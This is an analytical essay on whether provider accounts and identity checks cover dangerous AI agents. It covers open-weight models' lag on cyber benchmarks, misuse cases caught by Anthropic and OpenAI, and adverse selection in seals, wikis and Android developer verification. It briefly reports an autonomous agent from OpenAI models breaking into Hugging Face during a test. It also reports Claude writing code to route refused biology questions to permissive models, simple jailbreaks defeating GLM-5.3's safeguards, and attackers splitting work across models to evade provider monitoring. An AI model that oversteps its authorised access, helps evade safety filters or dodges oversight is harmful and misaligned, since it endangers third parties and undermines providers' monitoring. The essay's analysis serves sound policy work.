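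Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. For this analysis, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one scale. Most of them test how well a model can build an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 160. That put it between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162), which had come out in March and April, seven and six months earlier. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

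This lag, like Kimi's 93 days, is measured up to the date of the comparison. GLM-5.3 was available by mid-September, so its lag at release was at least a month shorter.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates from its own tests that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than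 short tasks, and because a model may stall when it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill.

It isn't clear that open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GLM-5.2, released in June, and found its general abilities similar to those of a closed model from December 2025 and its cyber abilities similar to those of one from February 2026. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general and four months behind in cybersecurity, the reverse of the pattern in Raschka's and Barry's figures.

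Whether a benchmark's questions are public could affect the measured lag more than its subject does. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work. Raschka's three-month figure may therefore understate how far open-weight models lag.

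For agents, the most relevant measure may be how long a task they can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months on this measure, so closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's four-month average for general ability in the first months of 2026. Mozilla also finds that the task length open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though that is a long way to extend a recent trend.

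All these lags are for models that need powerful hardware. Ergo's 1.1 trillion or so parameters would take up about 550 gigabytes even at half a byte each, while a good gaming graphics card holds a few dozen gigabytes. Someone who wants a nearly up-to-date agent without a provider's account has to buy or rent a powerful server. For people with ordinary equipment, the lag is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of the group's research, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

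### Why 90% of activity can be half of the harm

Suppose agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks in a month, 900,000 on hosted models and 100,000 on models that operators run themselves. One in 1,000 hosted tasks is malicious, and these cause an average of $1,000 of damage each. Self-run tasks are malicious three times as often, and each malicious one does three times as much damage, perhaps because no provider stops it partway through.

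The hosted agents then carry out 900 malicious tasks and the self-run agents carry out 300, but each group does $900,000 of damage. Hosted services account for 90% of the activity but half of the harm.

More generally, let s be the self-run share of activity, and let r be the expected harm from a self-run task divided by the expected harm from a hosted one. The hosted share of harm is

(1 − s) / [(1 − s) + sr]

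In the example s is 0.1 and r is 9. The table gives the hosted share of harm for other values of r.

| Harm per self-run task, relative to a hosted one | Share of harm if 90% of activity is hosted | Share of harm if 99% of activity is hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 90% | 99% |
| 3 times | 75% | 97% |
| 9 times | 50% | 92% |
| 30 times | 23% | 77% |
| 99 times | 8% | 50% |

If providers in the example prevented 60% of the harm from hosted agents, and none of the blocked attackers moved elsewhere, total harm would fall by 30%. Someone who knew only that 90% of activity was hosted might expect a 54% drop.

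Nobody knows the value of r. It should be above 1 if attackers avoid accounts more than other people do. But many people run their own models for innocent reasons, such as keeping company data private, which lowers the average. Weaker models also lower it, because some attacks will fail. Evidence about which models attackers actually choose would be a better guide than total token counts.

People sometimes choose open-weight models to avoid restrictions. In 2025, more than half of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter were for role-play, which Aubakirova and colleagues attribute partly to lighter content filters. Most of this is presumably harmless entertainment, so a preference for fewer filters is weak evidence of bad intent.

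A weaker model can also make up for some of its weakness if it is cheap enough to run many times. At advertised prices, one run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts would help with a difficult step only if the model sometimes got past it.

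An attacker also doesn't need the best model if a worse one can do the job. Epoch AI's index describes a test on the Firefox browser, whose developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Closed models were ahead of it at the time, but their lead didn't protect against that attack. So the claim that identity covers the agents that matter most is strongest for abilities that only closed models have, and those abilities change every few months.

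### How long the coverage lasts

People need an account with a provider to use a dangerous AI ability only until an open-weight model matches it. Suppose that takes five months. Accounts would then cover every user for most of the dangerous period if defenders need six months to make the ability harmless, but for only about 14% of it if they need three years.

The estimates above measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open-weight model, so they are an imperfect guide to how long a new ability will stay covered. A government deciding how to prepare needs to know when open-weight models will be as good as today's best closed one. In July, AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

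An open-weight model, GLM-5.3, came close to Mythos Preview within about five months. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that both were strong at building complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, which makes Mythos and competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, but Epoch AI's scores of 160 and 165 also put the two models fairly close together. AISI then found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. If it stays at about five months, abilities that first appeared in closed models in November 2026 will be available in open-weight ones by about April 2027.

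AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and defenders have used some of it. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. The benefit can outlast the lag because a flaw stays fixed for users who have installed the patch, even when more capable open-weight models arrive.

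Anthropic had to know who the defenders were to give them early access to the model. Attackers couldn't cancel this head start by refusing to identify themselves, because Anthropic only had to keep them from getting the same model for a few months.

The pessimistic view is that a few months are too short. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), writing in Lawfare, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands, and agreed.

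Once open-weight models gain an ability, it also stays available, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Those techniques didn't work on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Even if open-weight models always stay five months behind, the abilities available to someone with no account keep growing.

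After finding a flaw, defenders also need time to release a fix, and users need time to install it. If defenders take two months to find a flaw and one month to release a fix, a five-month lag leaves users two months to install it, while a three-month lag leaves them no time. Some users will never install the fix, and Epoch AI's Firefox test shows that publishing it can help attackers.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 known as "Black October". Lambert's best guess is that patching the internet has sped up, and that the strain on people who respond to attacks is a sign that the system is working. But Lambert also expects the rise in discovered vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. Both views are plausible, because a sudden rise in discoveries could mean that defenders are using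 their time well or that they had far more to fix than they could in a few months.

The lag helps less when nobody can fix the weakness in time. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes much longer than five months, so a short lag mostly postpones the danger from biological threats.

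For software, defenders can also make better use of the time before open-weight models catch up by releasing fixes sooner. Releasing a fix a month earlier gives users as much extra time to install it as delaying open-weight models by another month.

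## What providers catch when attackers use hosted models

Attackers can run open-weight models without a provider account, but many seem to prefer hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected Russian state spies, extortion gangs, propaganda agencies and weapons developers that Anthropic caught using its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In October 2026 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). These users hadn't opted out of hosted services, although many had lied about who or where they were.

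### A state-backed campaign on a hosted model

The best-known example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude for programmers that can run commands itself. According to AI CERTs, a company that certifies AI skills, Claude Code carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps.

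A government-backed group could presumably have paid for its own servers and run an open-weight model, but this one used a hosted model, which allowed Anthropic to detect it. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in September 2025, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations. It could see work aimed at many targets, which no victim could see from its own network. But Anthropic didn't catch the group in time to prevent the first break-ins.

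AI CERTs notes that some researchers urged caution because there had been little independent validation. Their caution is fair, since Anthropic held most of the evidence and, as a company that sells AI, has something to gain from a story about how capable its models are. The 90% figure also gives little indication of which steps mattered most. In the cases in its 2026 report, Anthropic found that people still chose the targets and decided how to profit, and that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. These concerns are mainly about how much Claude did by itself, and they give little reason to doubt that a capable group chose a hosted model.

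Closing the group's accounts didn't stop others from working the same way. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen similar operations from every class of attacker it investigated, helped by free software that organises a model's work during an attack.

### What attackers had done before they were caught

The table lists six cases from Anthropic's 2026 report. Anthropic picked the report's cases because they were notable or new, so they don't represent typical misuse.

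| Who used Claude | Scale of the operation | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations targeted | Theft of over 300,000 identity records from one government agency, among other data |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Many companies, some attacked through their suppliers | Theft of over a terabyte of data from one company, and of data belonging to about 200 customers of another |
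| One hacktivist | 42 organisations targeted | Internal access to at least 14 |
| A Chinese dating-app studio | More than 20 apps | AI personas posing as people in conversations with at least 25,000 users in two weeks |
| A French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles, most with little visible response |
| A weapons group in Yemen | Three rocket and missile programmes | One rocket test, apparently a failure |

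The first four operations had already done a lot of harm. Break-ins are especially hard to stop in time because they can be over quickly. In one of the extortion cases, the attackers started with a single stolen login token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google saw a similar case in the second quarter of 2026, in which attackers who had taken over a cloud resource planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. A provider that takes a day to review a warning would be too late in both cases, though it could still protect the next victim.

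Influence operations give providers more time, because propaganda still has to reach an audience after someone writes it. Anthropic rated eight of its nine influence cases on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. One case was in Category One, three in Category Two and three in Category Three. A Russian operation that broadcast daily through a radio station in the Central African Republic was the only one to reach Category Four.

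A ban may also do little damage to an operation that uses AI mainly for office work. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign it disrupted in October 2026 as Category Five, its first at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Much of the material they published was original research by people in Latin America who, Antoniuk says, apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Without ChatGPT, the operators would still have had their staff and front organisation.

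### What gave them away

Attackers often gave false details when they signed up, then revealed who they were in their conversations. Anthropic doesn't allow access from Iran, so three Iranian propaganda operations used VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country, and verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers. Yet they repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. Russian users whom OpenAI banned in August 2026 had also used VPNs to hide their location, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

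Anthropic found seven of its nine influence cases through its own detection systems or investigations, and the other two through tips. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, pointed Anthropic to the radio operation. OpenAI's warning about a repeat offender on its own platform led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya.

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated that single request and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to American models from countries Anthropic doesn't serve.

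Monitoring behaviour matters most when an attacker uses an honest customer's account. The hacktivist in the table worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The extortion gang used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the passport of every legitimate Anthropic customer would not have stopped either of them, because the records, and any agent identity that relied on the same account, would have led to the person whose key they had stolen.

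Account data was more useful for connecting one discovery to others. Anthropic linked 16 accounts to two Iranian surveillance units, and 29 to one man producing fake news in Bangladesh. It also found nine accounts belonging to a Russian team developing attack drones. Eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work, so a search for dangerous requests wouldn't have found them.

The dating apps show why these links matter. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing companion, and nobody could tell from a single exchange that the studio was charging people to talk to someone they believed was real. But most of the accounts came through networks that resell access to Claude, and Anthropic looks for those networks separately. Recognising one requires data about accounts and connections, but not the legal name of the person behind each account.

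Anthropic often asks users to verify their identity only after something else has raised suspicion, such as signs that an account is reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country. It bans users who don't verify. This spares most honest customers the check, but it may not stop an attacker who can use someone else's identity. One criminal group in the report tricked people into completing real identity checks for other services, then took over their verified sessions.

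Verifying identity can help more where a request looks the same whether its purpose is good or bad. A scientist studying how a virus evades the immune system may want to design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Anthropic concludes that filters can't reliably tell these purposes apart, and that providers should offer the most advanced biological help only through programmes that check the user and the institution. It also wants to keep records of what those users do, since some customers have agreements that providers won't retain any of their conversations.

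Correctly identifying a user's institution doesn't establish what the user intends. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An agent can also belong to a responsible company without being identifiable or safe. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that in July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an autonomous agent several days before OpenAI revealed that its own models had done it during a test.

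### Where banned users went

Some banned users came back. The operator of the biology platform regained access within days of Anthropic's ban, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's developer also changed its software so that it sent more permissive models the biology questions Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of that code, because the developer described it as a way to deal with unnecessary refusals.

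Companies with more money can prepare for bans in advance and treat lost accounts as a routine expense. Anthropic says operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

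OpenAI has also dealt with returning users and with users who combine providers. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes the return of an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam network in Cambodia and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Blocking registrations makes it harder for the scammers to return, but they could still try another provider.

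Tighter safeguards can push users to other models even without a ban. Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.3, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model. When Fable's safeguards interfered, it switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Stricter safeguards at one provider therefore help less if a rival with a similar model doesn't match them.

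Users who switch models to get around a filter sometimes get less help. Anthropic's filters blocked high-risk biology on its better models, so a researcher working on bird flu used two of its weakest ones for weeks. Anthropic estimates that those models provided mostly clerical help, and much less than a stronger one would have. The work the researcher did with them was therefore probably less dangerous than the work the filters prevented. The estimate makes Anthropic's own filters look effective, but it is plausible because Anthropic had judged those models unable to do expert-level biology.

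Other users already had tools that didn't depend on a provider. A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local computers with local AI models, so banning the consultant stopped further help with the design but didn't shut the system down. The weapons group in Yemen had built simulation software that worked without Claude, and a Chinese military researcher was already running a private model alongside Claude.

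These cases suggest that account bans work better against projects that still need a hosted model than against those that have already got what they needed from one. Users in these cases returned to hosted services under new names more often than they switched entirely to open-weight models. But Anthropic is far more likely to notice someone who comes back than someone who leaves and continues on a private server.

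Buying access after a ban can also be risky for the attacker. Anthropic found one group that advertised cheap access to Claude but gave customers a different model, along with software that stole their login details. The group then sold those details to other resellers. A banned user who can't tell an honest reseller from a thief has to spend more time or money to return, though this market also harms people who only wanted a discount.

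Copying a hosted model can eventually make an account unnecessary. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba's campaign, and more than 23 million to Moonshot, which makes the open-weight Kimi models. Anthropic also found that a model trained on copied conversations can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when few of those conversations are about these subjects, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic competes with these companies, and it is hard for outsiders to judge how much the copying improved their models. If it helped much, catching fraudulent accounts also slows the spread of these abilities to people who will never need an account.

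### Attackers who never had an account

Mitchell reports Google's finding that attackers use open-weight models as well as commercial ones to look for software flaws, build prototype attacks and develop malware. An earlier Google report covered malware that called AI models while it was running. These models included Google's Gemini and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, according to The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*.

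The name of the model doesn't show who was running it, because cloud companies rent out open-weight models too. Google also found attackers running AI on hijacked cloud accounts, where the account on file belongs to the victim. Hultquist (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, also discusses research on a service that was sold to criminals as an independent model but relied on commercial hosted ones. Its customers may have believed they had left the big providers while their requests were still going there.

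Attackers may also use different models at different points in their work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). They could ask a hosted model for the parts that look innocent and use a private model for the incriminating parts. The provider might then see nothing worth investigating, even though its model had done most of the work.

Providers' reports can't show what share of attackers use hosted models. Suppose 200 attackers use one provider, which catches 100 of them. It will catch the same 100 whether another 50 attackers run models privately or another 5,000 do, but the share of attackers using the hosted service is 80% in the first case and less than 4% in the second.

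The attackers a provider catches may also differ from those it misses. People who tell Claude the name of their propaganda office are easier to find than people who don't. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Their stricter safeguards and the limits on who can use Mythos may explain this, but attackers skilled enough to get past the safeguards may also be better at avoiding detection.

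Google can see more than a company that observes only its own model's users. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines data from Gemini with the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for clients. Mandiant can encounter attackers who have never used Gemini, but the traces on a victim's network may not show which model helped, or whether the attacker used AI at all.

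A better estimate would start with a sample of attacks, chosen regardless of who discovered them, and trace each one back to the model used. Investigators would still find hosted models easier to confirm, because they could ask a provider to search its records for matching activity, which isn't possible with a privately run model. Unless they counted the unresolved cases separately, they would overstate how many attackers have accounts with providers.

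## Who complies when compliance is costly

Many of the attackers that AI companies caught had used foreign phone numbers, stolen identities or thousands of fraudulent registrations to get accounts. Honest operators may not go to that much trouble. Someone whose agent checks train times for a few friends has little reason to pay $100 for an identity, while a fraudster who expects to earn thousands by looking trustworthy would pay it. If identification is expensive enough, dishonest operators could be more common among those who identify their agents than among those who don't.

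Economists call this adverse selection. George Akerlof's 1970 paper, *The Market for "Lemons"*, explains the underlying problem through the used-car market. Suppose half of the cars for sale are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will pay about $7,000, the average value. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers realise that only bad cars are left, they offer $4,000. Honest operators may stay out of an identity scheme for a different reason, because joining costs too much, but their absence also lowers the average quality of those who take part.

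Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling* explains when a costly signal can show employers which job applicants are able. A degree can do so even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able students find the degree easier to get than other students do. A flat registration fee, however, costs honest and dishonest operators the same, so it can keep out dishonest operators only if they have less to gain, and a fraudster often has more.

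### What a higher fee does

Suppose 1,000 honest agent operators would each gain between $0 and $1,000 from joining an identified tier, spread evenly over that range, and 100 dishonest operators would each gain $2,000. Operators apply if their expected gain exceeds the cost.

| Cost of applying | Audit | Honest operators in the tier | Dishonest operators in the tier | Dishonest share of the tier | Dishonest share of those outside |
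|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | None | 800 | 100 | 11% | 0% |
| $800 | None | 200 | 100 | 33% | 0% |
| $200 | Rejects 80% of dishonest applicants | 800 | 20 | 2.4% | 29% |
| Just over $400 | Rejects 80% of dishonest applicants | about 600 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| $800 | Rejects 80% of dishonest applicants | 200 | 0 | 0% | 11% |

Without an audit, raising the cost from $200 to $800 drives away 600 honest operators and no dishonest ones, so the dishonest share of the tier triples. A site would therefore be wrong to take the higher cost as a sign of quality. Only a cost above $2,000 would keep the dishonest operators out, and no honest operator would pay that.

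With an audit, a dishonest applicant has a one in five chance of gaining $2,000, worth $400 on average. Applicants pay whether or not they pass, so applying isn't worthwhile at $800 but is at $200, when about 20 of the 100 get in. A dishonest operator who kept applying would pay five times on average for each acceptance, while an honest one would pay once. The audit therefore makes the identity more expensive for dishonest operators than for honest ones, as Spence's condition requires.

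The registry gets no extra protection by charging $800 instead of just over $400, and it loses another 400 honest operators. If a better audit rejected 95% of dishonest applicants, a price just over $100 would deter them all, and about 900 honest operators would join.

These results depend on dishonest operators gaining more than honest ones. That is plausible for someone who wants to empty bank accounts, but not for a spammer who makes $0.50 per identity. Even a small fee would drive the spammer away. A fee without an audit can therefore improve a tier that mainly attracts low-profit abusers, but worsen one that attracts people after large sums.

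The last column of the table shows the effect on operators outside the audited tier. When the tier costs $800, the unidentified pool contains 800 honest operators and 100 dishonest ones, so a site that restricts the whole pool burdens eight honest operators for each dishonest one. When the price is just over $400, it burdens four. The honest operators left outside are those with the least to gain from joining, probably hobbyists and small companies. Small phone carriers were similarly slower to sign calls, partly because of the cost. Unidentified honest operators make attackers harder to pick out and also suffer the restrictions meant for attackers.

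### A seal that untrustworthy sites held more often

The best-known measurement of adverse selection online is Edelman's study of TRUSTe, which sold websites a seal to display if they met its privacy requirements. Edelman tested whether trustworthy sites were more likely than untrustworthy ones to hold the seal. If they weren't, seeing the seal should not make a visitor more confident in the site.

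To find out which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. It entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer, scanned for spyware, and looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman, who was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, compared its results with TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million of the most visited sites.

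Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of other sites. In terms of Edelman's condition, 0.38% of untrustworthy sites and 0.17% of trustworthy ones held the seal. Sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy after Edelman adjusted for popularity and type. The same was true among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which matters because a site with more features has more ways to fail.

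Only three of the 287 sites with a rival seal from BBBOnline, part of the Better Business Bureau, failed. That is about 1%, compared with roughly seven failures expected at the general rate. With so few failures, the difference isn't statistically significant, and in Edelman's table for sites with forms or downloads, the estimated difference is reversed. The data show fairly clearly that TRUSTe's members were worse than average, but they don't show that BBBOnline's were better.

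TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and BBBOnline up to $7,000, so price doesn't explain the contrast between the two seals. Their checks were quite different. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. According to Edelman, it had revoked only two certifications in ten years and had required no changes from members in response to the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards. BBBOnline examined applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own rules.

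TRUSTe's membership also got worse over time. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 1.8% of its members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had no tests from the earlier years and had to assume that sites hadn't changed. The trend is still plausible, because dishonest sites have no reason to want a seal until people trust it. An agent registry that seemed trustworthy in its first year could get worse in the same way.

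### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant first had to change something. It also argued that SiteAdvisor tended to err on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. It said that, of four members Edelman had criticised by name, two had left the programme, one had appeared on its list because of a database error, and the last would have to submit its software to a new certification programme.

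The rejection rate doesn't refute the criticism. If every rejected applicant was untrustworthy, and 5.4% of those accepted were too, then about 17% of applicants were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. In that case, untrustworthy sites were much more likely to apply for the seal, and TRUSTe's checks removed most of them but still left its members less trustworthy on average than other sites.

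The database error is a fairer objection because it put sites without a seal in Edelman's count. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the list had included at least six near-identical sites from the same company, some of them for 17 months or more. Even if all seven were among the 50 failures, removing them would leave 43 failures among 917 members, or 4.7%, still nearly twice the rate elsewhere. Edelman also noted that one of the two departed companies had been certified for at least 13 months and the other for at least eight, although their practices had been bad all along.

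TRUSTe's best point is that its seal concerned privacy policies. A site can send hundreds of emails a week and still follow a policy that permits it. The study therefore shows that TRUSTe's rules left out much of what visitors cared about, not that members broke them. A registry that certified only an agent operator's legal name could have the same weakness and attract operators who register under their real names but intend harm.

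### What wikis lost by requiring accounts

Requiring an identity can keep honest people away even when the identity is free. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis hosted on what is now Fandom, mostly about games, television and other fan interests. The wikis had let anyone edit without an account, then suddenly began requiring one. Accounts were free and didn't require a real name.

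Hill and Shaw compared the eight weeks before each change with the eight weeks after it, allowing for each wiki's existing trend. They counted an edit as bad if another user later undid it completely. Their estimates for a typical wiki were as follows.

| Edits per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that others undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that others kept | 617 | 409 | −34% |

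The wiki lost 208 useful edits a week to prevent 34 bad ones, or about six useful edits for each bad one. A measure of how long each edit's words survive later revisions fell by 44%. The share of edits that were bad fell from 6.7% to 2.4%, so an administrator who looked only at quality would have called the change a success.

More surprisingly, people who already had accounts also contributed less. Their useful edits fell by about 37%, even though the new rule only required them to log in. Hill and Shaw think that edits by unregistered visitors, even poor edits, prompt regular members to come back and improve a page. An online service that shut out unidentified agents could similarly lose some activity from identified ones. For example, a marketplace with fewer buyers' agents could become less attractive to sellers' agents. The effect is unlikely to be as large as on a wiki, though.

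The study is limited because the administrators chose to require accounts, and Hill and Shaw had no comparable group of wikis that didn't. Useful edits fell on 86 wikis but rose on 50. The number of new account holders rose by 22% overall, but that increase largely disappeared when Hill and Shaw left out the biggest wikis. An unpublished Wikimedia Foundation study found that overall productivity fell by 25% to 30% when a site asked contributors to register, which makes the main result more believable.

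The losses could be smaller for agents than for wiki editors. An agent operator can set up a signature once and let the software sign every request after that, while a visitor who wants to fix one comma has to create an account for a single edit. The drop in bad edits could be smaller too, because merchants who can register fake accounts in bulk and sell them for a few cents will not give up as easily as casual vandals.

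The value of what a site protects matters even more. Undoing a bad edit takes a few seconds, so Hill and Shaw conclude that most wikis should let unregistered people edit. If an unidentified agent could empty a customer's account, preventing one such theft might easily justify blocking six legitimate visits.

### Android developers have to register

Google is now trying something similar on a far larger scale, with real identity documents. Android users have long been able to sideload apps, or install them from outside Google's store. Under Google's new rules, a developer must verify their identity with Google and register each app, or the app will no longer install in the normal way on certified Android devices, which come with Google's services. F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source apps, puts these at more than 95% of Android devices outside China (The Hacker News, 2026). A developer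 who refuses to register therefore has few other Android users to reach.

Registration costs $25 for developers who aren't already on Google Play. OpenNET's *C января 2027 года начнётся повсеместное внедрение обязательной верификации разработчиков Android-приложений* (2026), a Russian news report, lists the other requirements. An individual must provide a name, home address, email address, phone number and photo of an identity document, while an organisation must confirm its website and supply an international business number. Developers must also prove they control the keys used to sign their apps.

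Google's Android developer verification rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven participating stores. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will begin extending the rules to every country in January 2027, starting with the same stores and adding all other sources over several months.

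Google argues for verifying Android developers mainly as a way to stop repeat offenders. In *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Google vice-president Frey (2025) writes that criminals hide behind anonymity, so when Google takes down one harmful app they can quickly release another. Verification is supposed to make a ban last. Frey compares it to an airport checking a traveller's identity separately from their bags, because Google will confirm who the developer is without reviewing the app.

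Frey also reports that Google found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded internet sources than from Google Play. This shows that sideloading is risky, but not how much verification would help. Google Play has required verification since 2023, but Google also reviews the apps there, and both could contribute to the difference. Comparing malware rates on Play before and after the requirement would be better evidence, but Frey says only that verification there has been helpful.

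The $25 fee will do little to deter someone who steals from bank accounts. Having to find another usable identity after each ban is a greater obstacle, but criminals can buy or steal identities, as Fox Tempest apparently did to sign malware. Verification should therefore work best against criminals who release many short-lived apps and earn little from each.

### Developers who won't give their names

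The strongest opposition comes from people who write free software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that volunteers and small teams with little money are likely to stop developing for Android. It also mentions developers who don't use their legal names and those who have reason to fear a government. Someone who writes a tool to help dissidents avoid surveillance would have to trust Google not to hand over the developer's details. A discount wouldn't help that developer, because the danger comes from being identified.

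F-Droid also says it can't force independent developers to register with Google, and can't register their apps for them without taking over the apps' identities, according to heise online's *F-Droid*. It argues that a developer's real name is irrelevant because users can be confident that each app comes from published source code. Publishing the code is a real alternative to checking identity because people can examine the software instead of its author. But someone competent has to read the code, and this doesn't work for apps whose code is secret.

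CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android* describes an open letter asking Google to drop the registration requirement for apps distributed outside its store. The signatories include the Tor Project and Proton, which both make privacy tools. They object partly on competition grounds, because the rule gives Google control over developers who had chosen to avoid its store.

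Google has made some concessions. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, announced free accounts for students and hobbyists that require no government ID and allow an app on up to 20 devices. Pogorelec reports that Google has since raised the limit to 50. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls an advanced flow, which includes checks meant to interrupt a scammer pressuring someone to install an app. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, notes that the extra effort this requires is deliberate.

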